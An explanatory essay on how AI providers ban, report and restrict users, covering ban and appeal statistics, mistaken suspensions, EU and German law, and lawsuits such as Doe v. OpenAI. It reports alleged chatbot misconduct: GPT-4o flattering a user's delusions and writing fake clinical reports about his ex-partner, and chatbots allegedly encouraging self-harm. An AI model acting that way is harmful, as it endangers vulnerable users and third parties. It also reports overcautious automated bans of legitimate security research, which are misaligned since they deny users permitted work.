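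Similar reports have had very different outcomes. In August 2026, Anthropic notified the police after a user threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle, but the user was not arrested or charged. OpenAI reported another Florida user to the FBI that year. Waldvogel and De Vynck write in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that he had allegedly spent months describing how he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and planned to wait by her car after volleyball practice. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to Tom's Hardware. Providers also face criticism when they do not report a user, as OpenAI did over the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

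The Florida user's months of detailed plans, with a named victim and a place, are much stronger evidence of danger than two messages in a diary. But a provider that waits for months of evidence may act too late, and Anthropic's reviewers had to judge the two messages without knowing whether the woman was serious.

Most of Anthropic's reports to outside bodies require less interpretation than a threat in a chat, which could be a plan, a joke, a scene from a novel or somebody venting. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. In 12,614 of these (84%), its software had matched an uploaded file to known abuse material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Only 193 concerned other forms of exploitation, such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child.

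### Restrictions, bans and police reports under the six questions

The table compares stricter filters, a ban for misuse and a report to the police.

| Question | Stricter filters | Ban | Police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Block harmful replies | Stop misuse, and sometimes deter it | Prevent an attack |
| Baseline | No worse off than a stranger | Worse off if the provider keeps prepaid fees or the user depends on the service | Possibly far worse off |
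| Scope | Prompts that the software flags | All use of the service, including harmless use | The user's life outside the service |
| Duration | Until violations become rare | Permanent | Out of the provider's hands |
| Message | A reason, if the provider explains the filter | A reason or an accusation, depending on the notice | An accusation to a third party |
| Side losses | Some innocent prompts | Possibly data, money and colleagues' access | Possibly arrest, legal costs and a criminal record |

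Stricter filters look the least like punishment, but they can't stop users like the Date Bait scammers, who mostly asked for things that no filter would block.

Banning scammers is easy to defend when even their harmless requests served the fraud. It is harder to defend banning someone who has made a few bad requests among years of ordinary ones, since a filter or a cap on messages might be enough. A provider also needs a reason to make a ban permanent. In *Kansas v. Hendricks*, the state had to show each year that it was still justified in holding a dangerous person. A provider could similarly let banned users reapply after a year, with stricter filters at first, unless they had planned something as serious as an attack on a hospital.

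The police report is the hardest to classify. If Anthropic's reviewers wanted only to prevent a shooting, any prison sentence is a side effect of their decision, and the state does the punishing. The same report would look more like punishment by the reviewers if the danger had clearly passed and they just felt that the user deserved to face charges. A defendant gets a lawyer and a judge before the state can convict, but the arrest comes first and can do lasting damage even to someone who goes free.

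A provider can control what it hands over to the police, though not what they do with it. In a case like the one in Florida, the threat and the message about the gun would be enough to start an investigation. The provider could keep the rest of the "diary" private unless a court ordered it to disclose more.

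## Mistaken bans, notice and appeal

When software wrongly flags a user as an attacker, the user loses their conversations and subscription, just as a real attacker would. A real attacker can probably guess why their account was closed, but a wrongly banned user may have no idea what to dispute. Providers publish little about how often they make this mistake, and a user's chance of getting it corrected depends partly on where they live.

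### How many bans Anthropic reverses

For each half-year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received, and how many bans it reversed on appeal (overturns). It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The total fell in the next half-year and then doubled, according to its August 2025 and January 2026 reports. It reached 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the July 2026 report. The table's last column shows overturns divided by appeals.

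| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the number overturned rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic's July report gives no reason for either increase. The company may have gained users, built better detectors, faced more people opening fake accounts in bulk, or made more mistakes, and the totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

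The totals also combine misuse with breaches of Anthropic's terms and regional rules. Anthropic added those breaches to its stated grounds for action in January 2026. The jump can't be due to the wider wording alone, because Anthropic was already using it when it reported 1.45 million bans.

Bans can rise without any rise in dangerous use, as one crackdown shows. In January 2026, Anthropic acted against other companies' coding tools that posed as its own tool, Claude Code, to get better prices and limits. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, acknowledged that the new safeguards had automatically banned some accounts in error. The people affected were mostly trying to write software cheaply. Shihipar's statement doesn't include the number of mistaken bans, so they may be a tiny part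 of the 11.4 million.

The last column of the table covers only users who appealed, so it is not Anthropic's error rate for all bans. In the first half of 2026, there were about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans. The other 965 users may have been guilty, or they may have opened a new account, moved to a competitor or never seen the email. The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in the period. If 10.6% of all bans were mistaken, about 1.2 million people would have wrongly lost their accounts. The true number could be between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or outside that range.

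The share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the share of bans that were mistaken. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 50 of the innocent users and 50 of the guilty ones appeal. Careful reviewers would overturn half of the appealed bans, although only a tenth of all the bans were wrong. Careless reviewers who upheld nearly every ban might overturn 5%, which would make the provider look more accurate. The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% might therefore mean that Anthropic's bans got worse or that its reviews got better.

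Not every overturned ban was a mistake. A provider may give a guilty user a second chance, or a reviewer may restore an account that should have stayed closed, as the plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* alleges happened with one reversed ban. The obvious way to measure the error rate is to have people who don't know the original decision review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. Anthropic could publish the result without helping attackers. It could also break down its ban total by reason, which would at least separate bans for ransomware from bans over subscriptions.

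### Why an accurate detector can ban mostly innocent people

When real violations are rare, wrong flags on accounts can outnumber correct ones, as with chats that a model closes by mistake. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 0.1% of them break the rules seriously enough to deserve a ban. If the detector flags 99% of these violators and 0.5% of everyone else, it will flag 99,000 accounts correctly and about 500,000 wrongly.

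| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,900,000 | 499,500 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 598,500 |

In this hypothetical example, only about 17% of flagged accounts belong to violators, because there are 999 innocent users for every violator. If the provider banned every flagged user, about five in six of those banned would be innocent. Providers don't necessarily ban people over one flag.

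Catching more violators would hardly raise the share of flagged accounts that deserve a ban, which would be about 17% even if the detector caught every violator. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 instead of one in 200, the share would rise to about 91%.

A service can also check each flag a second time before banning anyone. If a second detector were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 98% of the accounts that both flagged would be violators. In practice, their mistakes are likely to be related. If the first detector mistakes a security researcher taking apart malware for an attacker, the second probably will too, since both process the same text.

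A human reviewer can ask the researcher what they are doing. At five minutes per account, reviewing all 598,500 flags would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 30 people. That is expensive, but a company with 100 million users can presumably afford it. Five minutes may be too short for a hard case, but it is enough to notice that a "threat" comes from a film script.

Appeals are a poor substitute for this kind of review. Suppose the provider banned all the flagged accounts and 3.5% of the innocent users appealed, roughly the rate for all of Anthropic's bans in early 2026. Even if every appeal succeeded, the provider would restore about 17,500 accounts and leave 482,000 innocent users locked out.

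### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

OpenAI suspended some users by mistake on 5 June 2026. It confirmed on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring access. It did not publish the number of accounts or the cause.

Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring company's log, records when OpenAI posted updates. At 1:26 p.m., OpenAI announced that it was investigating, and just under two hours later it admitted the mistaken suspensions. It declared the affected services recovered at 4:09 p.m., but that evening it was still finding more affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits. It closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after the first notice. This was fast for a correction of a mass error, and OpenAI emailed the people affected.

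Madbaron (2026), a user in the Baltics, describes waking up to a ban, appealing at once and receiving an automatic rejection in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum. According to the post, OpenAI later restored the accounts of everyone who had waited, while those who had already appealed and lost stayed banned.

OpenAI disputes part of this. A support representative replied that the user's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. This ban may therefore have been unrelated to the error. However, the representative's account was not entirely reliable, since an earlier reply had dated the incident to 5 July. Nothing else in the thread settles whether early appeals kept people locked out.

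The representative wrote that once OpenAI has issued a final appeal decision, support can't override it or start a second review. The two sides agree on this, and it is more worrying than what they dispute. Appeals have to end at some point, or determined scammers would keep reviewers busy forever. But new evidence that the provider's systems were misfiring that week is a good reason to look again. The provider could rerun every appeal it rejected shortly before it discovered the fault, without letting users reopen their cases whenever they like.

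### The "Cyber Abuse" ban

The June incident was a technical failure. Mistakes also happen when the software works as designed but the provider has set the wrong rule, or at least one it later regrets.

In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j became suspicious of the advertisements on their 2025 Samsung television. They reverse-engineered the television's software and published what they described as extensive tracking of viewers. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that log4j used OpenAI's tools for the work and that OpenAI then banned them for cyber abuse.

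The ban came on 23 October, about two days after log4j's posts about the television. According to CafeF's Vietnamese report *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), OpenAI's email included the label "Cyber Abuse" and an appeal button, but did not identify any activity. Log4j reported losing about $500 and their accumulated usage-limit resets. They said they had never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, only to reverse-engineer software on their own machine, and blamed a primitive classifier.

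Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied publicly to the criticism, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. He said that people should not lose accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices and that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, does not prohibit it. He called the blocks largely accidental, attributed them to difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and said that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

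OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, after 11 days. According to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. OpenAI never told log4j what had triggered the ban, so a link to the television is plausible but not certain.

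This left other researchers unsure too. CafeF reports that on 24 October a user asked OpenAI to state whether people could analyse devices they owned with an ordinary account or needed approval through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security defenders. Gogineni answered part of the question two days later, but users would not normally look for a product's rules in one engineer's post on X, and they can't apply for approval unless they know they need it.

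Log4j also had an audience, as did Noah, the developer whose Google account was restored after a complaint on X reached the company's chief executive. Less visible users' experiences seem to vary a lot. CafeF quotes one who said OpenAI rejected their appeal within an hour with a standard letter, and another who said repeated appeals restored their account in about 20 minutes. Nobody has verified either story. If public embarrassment works better than the appeal form, users with the fewest followers will be left with most of the uncorrected mistakes.

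Mistaken bans can also weaken the protection they are supposed to provide by pushing users towards models they can run themselves. Log4j bought more computers to run AI models at home, where no provider can see or refuse the prompts. Matt Brown, a security consultant, said similar restrictions were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models, according to IBTimes UK. Brown used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, expects this kind of hacking to rely on such models in future. Log4j warned that their set-up made sense only for someone with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare, so most people will not go that far, but a capable attacker might.

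### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some banned users legal rights against the provider. Its duties become stricter the closer a service comes to publishing what its users write. The broadest category, intermediary services, includes search engines. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public, as a social network does.

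| Duty | Services covered | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate enforcement (Article 14) | All intermediary services | The provider must apply its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights |
| Reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | A clear, specific statement of the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision |
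| Complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms | A free complaint for at least six months, which the provider may not decide by automated means alone |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms | A certified independent body can examine the case, but its decision does not bind the parties |
| Warning before suspension (Article 23) | Online platforms | A warning before the platform suspends someone for frequently posting manifestly illegal content |

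An email that says only "Cyber Abuse" would fall well short of what Article 17 requires, where that article applies. Article 23 requires platforms to warn and then suspend people who keep posting obviously illegal material, but it does not require a warning before every ban for breaking a provider's own rules.

It is unclear whether the stronger duties protect someone banned over a private chat, because the chat is not public. OpenAI's public catalogue, where users can offer customised chatbots, looks much like an online platform. By contrast, if a user asks ChatGPT for ransomware in a private conversation, OpenAI may store the text but doesn't spread it to the public. A user banned for that request could argue that storing the text makes ChatGPT a hosting service, which would entitle them to reasons for the ban, though probably not to the complaint system.

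Providers differ on which of their services they describe as covered by the EU Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots, the developer forum and a video generator among the services covered. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Codex and the API are not on the list, so a researcher in log4j's position might have trouble relying on the DSA even in Europe. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. It describes action against illegal web addresses in search, but does not specify which bans carry a right to complain.

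These reports are also hard to use for counting mistaken bans. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in its report, so the "suspensions" could include many people who never lost access. The company may also count several actions against one piece of content.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million over the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

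ChatGPT's designation as a Very Large Online Search Engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties that concern risks across the whole service, so it does less for a banned user than its name suggests. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer from the model alone or search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a system related to search.

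They also point out that the new tier brings independent audits and lets approved researchers request data about systemic risks. If a researcher could persuade regulators that mass mistaken bans threaten users' fundamental rights, they might finally get the data to work out an error rate for OpenAI's bans. That argument would be hard to make about a search engine, but easier if people increasingly depend on the same account for information and work.

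The forum user is in the Baltics, and all three Baltic states belong to the EU, where the DSA protects people whatever their nationality. If the complaint rules cover the ban, OpenAI is not allowed to reject the appeal by software alone, and the user can take the dispute to an outside body even after OpenAI has called its decision final. If the rules don't cover it, the forum may be the user's last resort.

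### The German rulings on hearing the user

German courts have gone further than the DSA on one point, by requiring a social network to let users respond before it blocks them. In August 2018, Facebook deleted two users' hostile posts about migrants under its ban on hate speech and temporarily stopped both users from posting, commenting or using Messenger. The users sued, and on 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled largely in their favour.

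The court did not object to Facebook's having rules. According to Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, it accepted that the company may forbid speech that the criminal law allows and may block people who break its rules. But German law invalidates standard contract terms that unreasonably disadvantage the customer. To decide what was reasonable, the court weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. It held that Facebook's terms had to promise four things:

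- to tell users about a deleted post, at least afterwards, and about a block in advance
- to give the reason
- to let the user respond
- to make a new decision after that response.

Facebook's terms promised none of this, so Facebook had no valid basis for the deletions or the blocks. The court ordered it to restore the posts, however unpleasant they were. UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021) reports that Facebook's lawyer had called a prior hearing "completely impractical", arguing that there are hundreds of cases a day and that each new insult encourages like-minded people. In *Endurteil v. 14.12.2021*, the Munich Higher Regional Court applied the federal court's rulings and held that users can in principle demand that a network not block them again if its terms lack these promises.

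An AI provider would have two good arguments against extending the rulings to its own bans. A chat with an assistant is usually private, so losing it restricts a person's public speech much less than losing Facebook does. The DSA also now covers many of the same issues and generally lets users complain after a ban, which may leave less room for a German rule about hearings before one. But the law on unfair contract terms is not limited to social networks, and Etteldorf stresses that the court relied on ordinary contract law, without assuming that a private company has constitutional duties of its own.

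The lawyer's objection about speed is stronger for some bans than for others. A week's notice would give the ransomware user time to finish. The provider could instead block the dangerous requests at once and hear the user before deciding on the rest of the account. For someone like log4j, who was taking apart their own television, asking a question first would have done almost no harm and could have prevented the ban.

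### What American contracts allow

No general federal law in the United States gives a banned user of an AI service a right to an explanation, a hearing or an appeal. The user's rights come mostly from the contract, which the provider wrote. Anthropic's contract allows suspension without notice. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, but it does so voluntarily and can decide how carefully to read the appeals.

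A German court that applied the Facebook reasoning would probably object even to Anthropic's European terms, because they let the company ban a user without notice if it believes there was a material breach. A hearing is meant to test that belief. The exception for urgent security concerns would be easier to defend.

The contrast matters most when the provider has made a mistake. Suppose an American and a German who have broken no rules both lose their accounts because of the same faulty filter. The German may have a legal argument that the provider must investigate, while the American has to hope that it chooses to. No court needs to get involved if the provider gives both of them a reason and a proper review.

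Explaining a ban carries some risk, because scammers who learn which phrase triggered the detector will avoid it. But the provider can usually describe the conduct without describing the detector. A notice such as "On 21 October you asked for help extracting passwords from a device that did not appear to be yours" would reveal little about how the software works, and an innocent user could answer it. When the police are investigating a planned attack, the provider may have to delay even this kind of notice.

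### Why an unexplained ban feels like punishment

Suppose a provider bans an innocent researcher only to prevent hacking. The ban is not a punishment by the standard that matters most in the six questions, which is the provider's aim. But the researcher can't observe that aim. They see that they lost their work and money shortly after being accused of "abuse", and they would see the same thing if the provider wanted to hurt them.

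A mistaken ban is worse than an ordinary fault, such as a server failure, because it accuses the customer of wrongdoing. Hart's definition of punishment includes supposed offenders, so an innocent user can still be punished, and has every reason to take the accusation personally. Zadro and colleagues found that a computer can hurt people by leaving them out of a ball game, so an automatic ban that costs someone $500 can probably hurt them too.

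An innocent user also has a harder time getting a ban lifted than a guilty one. A scammer can promise to stop scamming, but a security researcher banned by mistake has no abuse to stop, and promising not to do it again would sound like a confession. If the researcher doesn't know which activity triggered the ban, the only safe response is to avoid everything that resembles security research, which is presumably far more than the provider meant to deter.

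A ban can become a punishment because of how the provider handles the appeal, but not because the user feels hurt. A mistaken ban can be purely preventive for as long as the provider honestly believes the user is dangerous. Once the provider learns that the user is harmless, prevention is no longer a reason to keep the account closed. If it keeps the account closed anyway because the decision is "final", it is punishing the user for an offence it knows they did not commit.

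After a mistaken ban, the provider should restore access, return any credit and subscription time the user lost, and explain what went wrong. Log4j got an apology but no explanation, so they can't know whether taking apart another television will get them banned again.

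## Claims that a provider must cut off a dangerous user

A woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco under the name Jane Doe says the company was wrong to restore the account of her ex-boyfriend, whom she accuses of using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI told him in August 2025 that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account. It used the same words in November 2026 when it wrote to the security researcher log4j about their account.

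### Doe v. OpenAI

Almost all the public facts in this case come from one side. In her *Complaint* (2026), Doe acknowledges she has no direct access to her ex-boyfriend's chat logs. She relies mainly on reports he generated with ChatGPT and on emails between him and OpenAI, which he copied to her. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI wrote to him, but not of what its staff saw in his account.

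Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. GPT-4o's responses allegedly encouraged both beliefs. When she urged him to get help in July 2025, he answered that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

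On 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day and told him it would not consider another. The next day it restored the account and apologised.

Doe alleges that a person on OpenAI's safety team reviewed the account and restored it, even though it contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The Daily Journal quotes attorney Nathan Mubasher, who finds this decision much harder to defend than the AI's behaviour because a person made it "with full information". But Doe knows the titles from a screenshot that her ex-boyfriend sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the chats may not have existed when the reviewer looked.

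The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026), guesses that it refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnea suffocate their unborn babies. That theory might also explain the original flag, though only OpenAI's records could confirm this. His files included a document about 400 million such suffocations a night, which a detector could conceivably misclassify as plans to kill people. If so, the reviewer may have correctly found no weapon but missed the stalking because the flag pointed to the wrong danger.

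OpenAI soon had better evidence that the man was dangerous. Within about two days of getting his account back, he emailed its Trust and Safety Team a link to a report that used Doe's full name. He also wrote that he was producing 215 scientific papers faster than he could read them. OpenAI told him to check that he was logged into the right account. On 13 November, Doe reported him as her stalker and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The next day, OpenAI's support desk called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

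According to her sworn *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), later messages showed that he still had access. By the end of December, he was leaving voicemails threatening to injure her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there, so on 8 April the court ordered his release.

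Doe sued the next day. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), she asked for a short emergency order that would make OpenAI do five things:

- keep him off all its products
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT
- alert the police and anyone else he seemed to threaten
- preserve his chat logs and give them to her.

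OpenAI had already suspended the account. The company says it did so on 8 April, while Doe's lawyers wrote that it agreed to suspend the user on 9 April, after they had told it about the application.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). There seems to be no public report of the court's decision at that hearing. The account may have stayed locked, under a longer order or by OpenAI's choice, or it may have been reopened.

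### Why a court order is different from a company's decision

OpenAI argued at the April hearing that the order might violate the man's right to free speech. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh agreed that the order raised serious concerns. Their combined argument has five steps.

1. The First Amendment limits the government and not private companies, so OpenAI may cut off a user without raising any constitutional problem.
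2. A court is part of the government, so the government is acting when a judge orders OpenAI to cut off the same user.
3. People use ChatGPT to write and to find information, so an order that takes it away restricts their speech.
4. An order that blocks someone from using a service for any purpose restricts far more speech than the harmful part.
5. A court should hear a person before restricting their speech, and Doe's ex-boyfriend was not a party to the case.

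For the second step, Volokh cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* and *NRA v. Vullo*, two U.S. Supreme Court cases about officials who pressed private businesses to drop publications or clients. OpenAI made the argument in the fourth step, relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it also kept them from reading the news, looking for jobs and taking part in public debate. According to Volokh's research assistant, who followed the hearing, OpenAI argued that the order had the same fault because it would stop the man from using ChatGPT even to look something up.

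*Packingham* is an imperfect match. North Carolina's law covered a whole class of people, including many who had finished their sentences, and barred them from much of the social internet. Kahn's order covered one man and one company's service for about three weeks, after specific allegations that he had misused that service. But the man has a stronger claim than the sex offenders did in one respect, because they had been convicted, while the criminal court dismissed the charges against him.

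The fifth step is the hardest to answer. OpenAI mentioned the man's rights, but it was defending itself against a lawsuit, and its interests could easily differ from his. As far as Volokh could tell, the judge did not discuss those rights.

Volokh does not call the order unconstitutional. Courts can restrict the speech of people they jail or commit, and he accepts that an emergency order might be justified, especially when a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell. But he doubts a judge can impose one in a separate lawsuit between two other parties.

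The legal position therefore depends entirely on who makes the decision. OpenAI's suspension of the account in early April raised no constitutional question, but the judge's order to continue it did, even though the user was locked out either way.

### The plaintiff's case from danger

The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Doe's application does not answer the free speech objection and argues instead from the danger to her. California judges deciding on an emergency order consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and compare the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger case on one point lets the plaintiff show less on the other. Doe feared violence from a man who had just left custody. Her lawyers wrote that OpenAI, which routinely closes accounts, would suffer "no harm whatsoever".

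This comparison leaves out the person who loses the account, because he is neither the plaintiff nor the defendant. Including him makes the decision closer but probably doesn't reverse it, since three weeks without one chatbot is a small loss compared with a serious risk of violence. One of Doe's lawyers said the man had threatened her again since his release, according to Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*. If so, the judge had a good reason to act before hearing from him.

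Doe also had reason to seek a court order rather than rely on OpenAI's voluntary suspension. The company had closed this account before and reopened it within a day, and an order would bar it from doing so again.

It is less clear how much the lockout protects Doe. The man didn't need AI to leave voicemails or to text "Who is going to kill you?" He allegedly used ChatGPT to convert one threatening message into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, but free tools do the same. ChatGPT contributed far more to the fake reports, which it produced in large numbers and made to look like clinical documents. A lasting ban in August might have prevented many of those reports, but not the threats.

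The chat logs and warnings would probably protect the potential victim more than the ban, since they might reveal what the user was planning. They would also leave him free to keep writing, but handing over his private conversations would compromise his privacy.

Doe's lawsuit also asks the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. This remedy is narrower than a ban. It would have blocked the fake reports but left him free to use ChatGPT for everything else.

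Doe's application relies on her negligence claim, which requires her to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. Her lawyers rely on a California rule that people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk of harm from a third person's foreseeable conduct, so much depends on what the provider could foresee. In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the shooting has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

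OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance against Doe, who had reported her stalker by name. But courts should be careful about treating every automated flag as knowledge of a danger, because a provider could then reduce its liability by monitoring less. A duty to act on a detailed report from a named victim would avoid most of that problem, since monitoring less wouldn't prevent such reports.

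### What the Tumbler Ridge ban left undone

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over violent content. It considered alerting Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* gives that threshold as a "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

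CP24 (2026) reports that she got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that it has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

A fully effective ban might not have prevented the shooting either. The romance scammers that OpenAI banned were using ChatGPT to run their fraud, so losing access at least interrupted it. But a shooter needs a gun and a place to use it, and a provider can't take away either. Closing the account also doesn't warn anyone, and the provider can no longer see what the person writes unless they return and the provider recognises them.

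After the shooting, OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and point people in distress to local helplines. In a passage of the letter quoted by Island Social Trends, OpenAI wrote that under the new rules it would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today. In April, Doe's lawyers cited these promises against the company, arguing that she was only asking it to do what it had already told a foreign government it would do.

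A report in June might not have prevented the attack in February, because the police might have found nothing they could act on. But the old threshold was badly suited to cases like this, because a person eight months away from an attack may have no imminent plan to detect. Relaxing the requirement of an imminent plan means reporting people earlier, when it is harder to distinguish someone who will act from someone who is only fantasising. The police will question more people who were never going to hurt anyone, and some of them may stop confiding in a chatbot or anyone else.

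### Ending a conversation for the user's own protection

Some lawsuits concern danger to the user. Doe complains that GPT-4o "stayed engaged no matter how dangerous the conversation became". Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

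The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Rinkerman (2026) discusses in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed much of his mother's lawsuit to proceed, including her negligence claim. The judge held that she had adequately alleged a duty of care but did not decide whether her allegations were true.

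People who want chatbots to end such conversations can argue that every further reply may make things worse. Doe's lawyers cite a 2026 preprint by Chandra and colleagues, which argues that flattering chatbots can lead even ideally rational users into delusion. If constant agreement causes the harm, ending the chat would stop it, at least until the user opened another, but the model could also continue the conversation and stop agreeing.

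The opposing argument is that closing the chat may abandon a person in crisis, which is why Anthropic tells Claude to keep talking to users at imminent risk. Doe's ex-boyfriend wrote that ChatGPT "did what no person did: it listened". While waiting for OpenAI to restore his paid subscription, he emailed the company in capital letters, begging it to call him and saying it was a matter of life or death. He was already very unwell, so his emails don't prove that losing access harmed him. Still, a man who believes that powerful enemies are watching him could easily take a closed chat as proof. Doe's lawyers argue that reopening the account also fed his delusions, by confirming that he had been right.

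Lawsuits can't settle whether it is riskier for a chatbot to stay in a conversation or leave it, because they come from conversations that went badly while the chatbot stayed. They leave out the conversations that helped people. If a chatbot leaves and the person then comes to harm, the log may show no obvious mistake. A provider that changes its policy could get better evidence by comparing how often similar users contact a helpline before and after the change.

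In many cases, the model could stop the harmful part of the conversation without ending the chat. The chatbot in *Garcia* could have dropped its character, told the boy it was a program and directed him to people who could help. Ending the chat would have spared him its final replies but left him alone.

In May 2026, OpenAI also introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult user name a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. The feature addresses part of the worry about abandonment, but it would not have covered a 14-year-old. It also requires the user to trust someone. Doe's ex-boyfriend wrote that "zero" of the people he knew were qualified to give an opinion on him, so he might not have named anyone.

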